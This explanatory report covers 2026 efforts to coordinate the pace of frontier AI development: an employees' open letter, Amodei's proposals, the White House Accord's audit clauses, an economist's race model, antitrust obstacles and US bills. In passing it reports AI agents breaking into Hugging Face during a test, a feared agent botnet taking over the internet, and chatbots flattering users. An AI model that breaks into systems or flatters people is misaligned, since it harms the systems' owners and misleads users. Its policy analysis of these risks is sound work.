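Anthropic and OpenAI could each stop their own training, but neither could make the other or Google stop. In the second half of 2026, AI company staff, executives and politicians tried to reach an agreement that would cover the whole industry. The only agreement they had reached by December was the White House Accord, in which six companies promised safety checks but did not agree to limit how fast they develop or release AI.

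### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers urged the US government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping them. The signers used "automated development" to mean AI that does the research for its successors.

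The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports that earlier, on 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

The signers wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure", according to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

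By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It is good evidence that many people who build these systems, some of them senior, think competition limits their employers' choices. It is much weaker evidence of what the companies would sacrifice, because a company can ask a government for tools without giving anything up.

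### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that companies should slow down now. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had just committed to doing.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

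Amodei gave two reasons for the urgency. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was that he thought the agents in the Hugging Face break-in would have been far more dangerous if they had been more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

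He had not supported the slowdown others proposed in 2023 because he didn't see what researchers would have done with the time. Models then were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he believed that another year or two of research on existing models could greatly reduce the risk. If he is wrong, the slowdown would mostly postpone the danger.

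Anthropic could admit evaluators without anyone's permission. This helps in game B of the two-lab example, where a lab will wait if it can see that its rival is waiting. But the evaluators don't limit how fast any lab moves. Amodei needed his competitors to agree to such a limit, and he acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support.

### What six companies signed

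On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the Accord is not only about future systems.

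Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through the text almost clause by clause. Each company that trains or deploys frontier models promises four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
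- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that lawmakers might later make these checks compulsory, and promised to carry them out whether or not that happened.

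Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported that it names no consequences for a company that ignores it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. Amodei told reporters that day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

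The board committee could still make a difference if the reports reach it before the launch. When Google's reviewers objected to Bard, the people who decided to go ahead included those responsible for releasing it. A committee of independent directors has less to gain from a particular launch date. But the Accord sets no minimum testing time and does not require a company to hold a model back until it has fixed a problem.

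The auditors also check only whether a company's controls work as the company intended. An auditor at Meta would have had no reason to object to chatbots having romantic conversations with children, because Meta's own standards allowed it. The Accord's examples of risk concern weapons and hacking, so an audit might not cover companion chatbots or flattery like GPT-4o's.

The companies also do not promise to publish the results. Each lab may therefore see only its own audit results, even though labs usually use a rival's carelessness as an excuse to relax their own safeguards.

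### A model of three racing labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the Texas A&M University economist Gan built a mathematical model of a race between labs and applied it to the Accord. Gan concluded that the Accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by speeding up.

The race begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to customers. If the share for capability research is *x*%, a lab finishes after

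12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*)) months.

A lab that spends 50% of its computing power on capability research finishes the race in 18 months. Halving that share to 25% delays the finish only to about 22 months, because quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace. A lab's total computing power also doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each stage. To stretch the race to 69 months, a lab has to cut the share spent on capability research to about 0.06%.

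A catastrophe could start at any of the three labs and would destroy the value of all of them. The risk at any moment depends on how capable the models are and how fast they are changing. A year of safety research reduces the risk at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. A slower race gives researchers more time before each stage, but it also leaves the labs exposed to the risk for longer at each one.

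Gan adds up the risk over the race as a cumulative hazard, *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A 75% probability corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

The labs also compete for commercial leadership, which makes up half of their combined value. Each has a one in three chance of winning it if all three arrive together, but a lab that arrives a year before the other two has a 55% chance.

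A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers *H* by at least 0.083. That threshold has three parts:

- 0.0025 because money later is worth less than money now;
- 0.005 because the lab ignores the danger its research creates for the other two;
- 0.075 because a month's delay gives its rivals a better chance of the prize.

If one rule set the same research share for all three labs, only the 0.0025 would remain. The labs would have to take the whole danger into account, and none would fall behind by waiting, since the others would wait too. They would then accept a month's delay for about one thirty-third of the safety benefit that a racing lab requires.

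| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no reward for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

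A rule that allows 0.06% for capability research nearly bans it, and no government has proposed anything like that. The version with at most a year's delay is more realistic. It reduces the risk by much less, but 28 percentage points is still a large reduction.

In this model, a common rule would not necessarily reduce the number of product launches. The rule limits research and leaves more computing power for customers, so a lab could keep releasing products based on its existing models.

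### One careful lab, or better audits

If one lab adopts the 0.06% share alone, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point drop is about 27% of the drop when the same limit binds all three labs.

Most of this improvement comes from the careful lab removing its own share of the risk. Even if its rivals ignored it completely, the risk would fall to about 61%. The rivals have little reason to do much more, because each still wants to beat the other to the prize.

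A promise by all three labs to slow down would not solve this, because each lab would gain by speeding up again once the others had slowed to 0.06%, just as a lab in game A gains by launching when its rival waits. The promise would need a penalty for breaking it, which the Accord does not have.

Gan estimated what audits could achieve by assuming that they made every lab devote more computing power to safety. When safety's share rises from 5% to 25%, the labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, because greater safety makes speed less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same share for safety. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would cancel roughly 26 to 34% of the benefit by racing faster.

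Gan treats this result as disappointing, but it compares well with the alternatives that companies might accept. If every lab spent 25% on safety, the risk would fall slightly more than if one lab halted almost entirely, and about three quarters as much as under a common rule with a one-year delay. But the Accord doesn't require such spending, and a company could satisfy its auditor with the safety team it already has.

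### Which numbers are assumptions

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them from data. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, and that the prize is half the industry's value. Gan then chose how much a head start matters so that labs in the model would put the assumed 50% of their computing power into capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the attraction of the prize would have to be for labs to race that hard despite so much danger, but it cannot prove that the prize drives real labs.

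The results are sensitive to several of these choices:

- If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.
- If a full-speed race lasts 36 months, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and lowers the risk from 75% to about 4%.
- If a head start matters half as much, the labs put only 8% into capability research, and the risk is 49% even without a rule.
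- If safety research produces no useful knowledge, slowing down makes a catastrophe more likely, because the labs spend longer exposed to the same danger.

The last of these is Amodei's question about what to do with the extra time. His answer and Gan's result both depend on safety researchers learning quickly, and nobody has measured how quickly they learn. Gan set the learning rate so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, an effect that is another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. At three quarters of that rate, racing labs in the model go to their 95% limit and the risk reaches 89%.

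The share of the problem that comes from the prize for speed is even less certain. Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan does it first, but only 39% if Gan first makes each lab count the danger to the others. The average of the two is 65%, and it falls to 44% when the full-speed risk is 25%. When the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value for the head start makes the labs choose 50%, because impatience and indifference to the other labs already push them past it.

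This matters because median estimates in surveys of AI researchers have been 5 to 10%. Those surveys did not specifically cover a full-speed race, for which the risk should be higher. Still, someone who thinks the danger is small would learn little about the pressure on labs from Gan's main figures.

### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge many others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back better models for six months, a court might see this as either a safety measure or an agreement to sell customers an inferior product.

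A company can legally slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, and can explain its decision in public. But the easiest way to reassure a rival is to share details of training schedules and launch dates in private, which raises antitrust concerns. The law therefore hinders the easiest remedy for game B.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The Associated Press reports both positions in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), an article about a lawsuit that chatbot subscribers filed on 18 September. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

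The subscribers will need to show that executives agreed to a slowdown, not just that each of them favoured one. The companies' behaviour that autumn doesn't help the subscribers' case much. OpenAI launched more than twenty products on the day its president signed the Accord, and Google released four models in seven weeks. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation if a company's lawyers respond by advising executives not to talk to rivals about pacing.

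Most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). In guidance, regulators could list the subjects companies may discuss, such as test methods and security incidents, and leave the law in place for everything else. Guidance would protect companies less than an exemption, because private plaintiffs could still sue and a court could disagree with the regulator.

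The Justice Department already applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures and work on standards. Gan thinks this supports treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, though the model does not show that an exemption would be harmless. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in a client alert, which Gan cites, that even the Accord's regular meetings might cause legal trouble.

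Companies avoid most of this difficulty if a government sets the limit. They are generally allowed to lobby for a law together, and obeying it is not a conspiracy. The staff who signed the July letter took this route by addressing the government rather than one another's employers.

### Approval, speed limits and release windows

By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, but Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Two of the proposals would intervene more directly in when companies release models or how fast they develop them.

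Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The final decision to launch would then sit outside the company, so an executive who had promised the press a date could not overrule the testers. If the law had existed in May 2024, OpenAI would have needed approval to release GPT-4o the day before Google's conference. It would have covered the 2025 update that made the model flatter users only if the regulator counted a change to an existing model as a release.

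Approval before release would do less about the race in Gan's model, where the danger comes from research. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in a test. A lab could also use an unapproved model to develop the next one, and it might finish its models sooner to get ahead of rivals in the queue for approval.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, could govern both training and launches. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Of these proposals, only this one could produce a common rule like Gan's. The liability provision would also discourage premature launches, because a company that expects to pay for accidents gains less by releasing an undertested product.

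Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole race lasts in Gan's main scenario. This comparison shows how a sensible limit could come too late, though it is not a prediction about real labs.

Fixed release windows would apply only to launches. For example, every lab might be allowed to release new frontier models only in the first week of each quarter. A lab could then no longer gain a day's publicity by releasing just before a rival's conference, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or move a release up by 15 minutes, as Anthropic reportedly did in February 2026. If a rival finished a model early, everyone would know that customers could not get it before the next window.

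The weakness of such windows is the long wait after missing one. A lab that finds a fault just before the deadline and needs two more weeks would have to wait about 13, so its managers would have a stronger reason than now to call the fault minor. Monthly windows would shorten the wait but give less protection against a rival's early launch. It might be better to require finished test results a month before each window, so that any argument about whether a model is ready happens before anyone has announced it.

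The table compares these measures with the Accord and with a June 2026 executive order. According to Ferraro's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order directs agencies to set up a voluntary government review that developers could enter 30 days before a release.

| Measure | Effect on training | Effect on launches | Would it bind every lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
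| Executive order, June 2026 | None | Government review 30 days before release | No, voluntary |
| White House Accord | Monitoring and audits, no speed limit | Monitoring and audits, no approval | No, voluntary |
| MONITOR Act | No speed limit | Approval before release | Yes, in the US |
| SAFE AI Act | Possible limits on growth in capabilities | Regulator could block dangerous models | Yes, in the US |
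| Fixed release windows | None | Releases only on set dates | Only if a law required them |

### The case against a common limit

A common limit on research could protect the companies that are already ahead. If every lab must use the same share of its computing power for research, the labs stay in roughly the order they started in. Anthropic would benefit from this more than Meta, which is one reason to be wary when a leading company proposes a slowdown. A ceiling on capabilities would instead let slower companies catch up while the leaders waited.

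Gan's results also give regulators a reason to prefer fewer companies, since two labs race less hard than three in the model. But the model leaves out prices, and customers could pay much more if the market had only two suppliers.

The worry about collusion is practical as well as legal. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint profits, which is also what a cartel would do. In the model, this rule leads to a much safer outcome because a catastrophe would ruin the labs. In practice, companies allowed to discuss the speed of research could use the same meetings to agree on prices, or call a delay a safety measure when it mainly saves them money. A limit is less risky in this respect if a regulator sets it and explains it in public than if the companies negotiate it themselves.

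Delay also harms people who would have benefited from the technology. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Gan's common rule postpones the end of the race by 51 months, and at the model's discount rate of 3% a year, the labs lose about 12% of the value of arriving. That calculation leaves out patients and customers. It also leaves out everyone outside the labs whom a catastrophe would harm, so including all the omitted people would not necessarily strengthen the case for speed.

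How much delay is worth accepting depends mainly on the size of the danger. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% should accept several years' delay if that would bring it below 6%. For someone who puts it at 5%, delay can lower the risk by at most five percentage points, so they may reasonably prefer the cures.

The hardest problem for an American rule is that it would not bind competitors abroad. In about six months, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Amodei himself warned in July about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States, Willison reported.

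Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make a limit harder to enforce. No regulator can recall a model that people have already copied, and a company that must wait for approval may have to compete with a free model released without it. Another letter that July defended open models as part of a long tradition of sharing software. Anthropic did not sign it. Amodei said the company had never advocated banning open models but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

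Distillation also partly answers the objection. If foreign labs keep up by learning from American models, they will slow down somewhat when those models improve more slowly. Gan also finds that openness could replace a rule. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. But real labs publish late and keep some work secret, and publishing would help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

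A limit could also cause a delay shorter than the American lead. In Gan's main scenario, a common share of 25% for capability research delays the end of the race by about four months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 66%. A share of 10% delays it by about ten months and lowers the chance to 52%. If the lead is about six months, as the comparison between Mythos and GLM-5.3 suggests for hacking, American labs could get some of this benefit without being overtaken. A longer delay would need China's cooperation, or evidence that Chinese labs were slowing down too.
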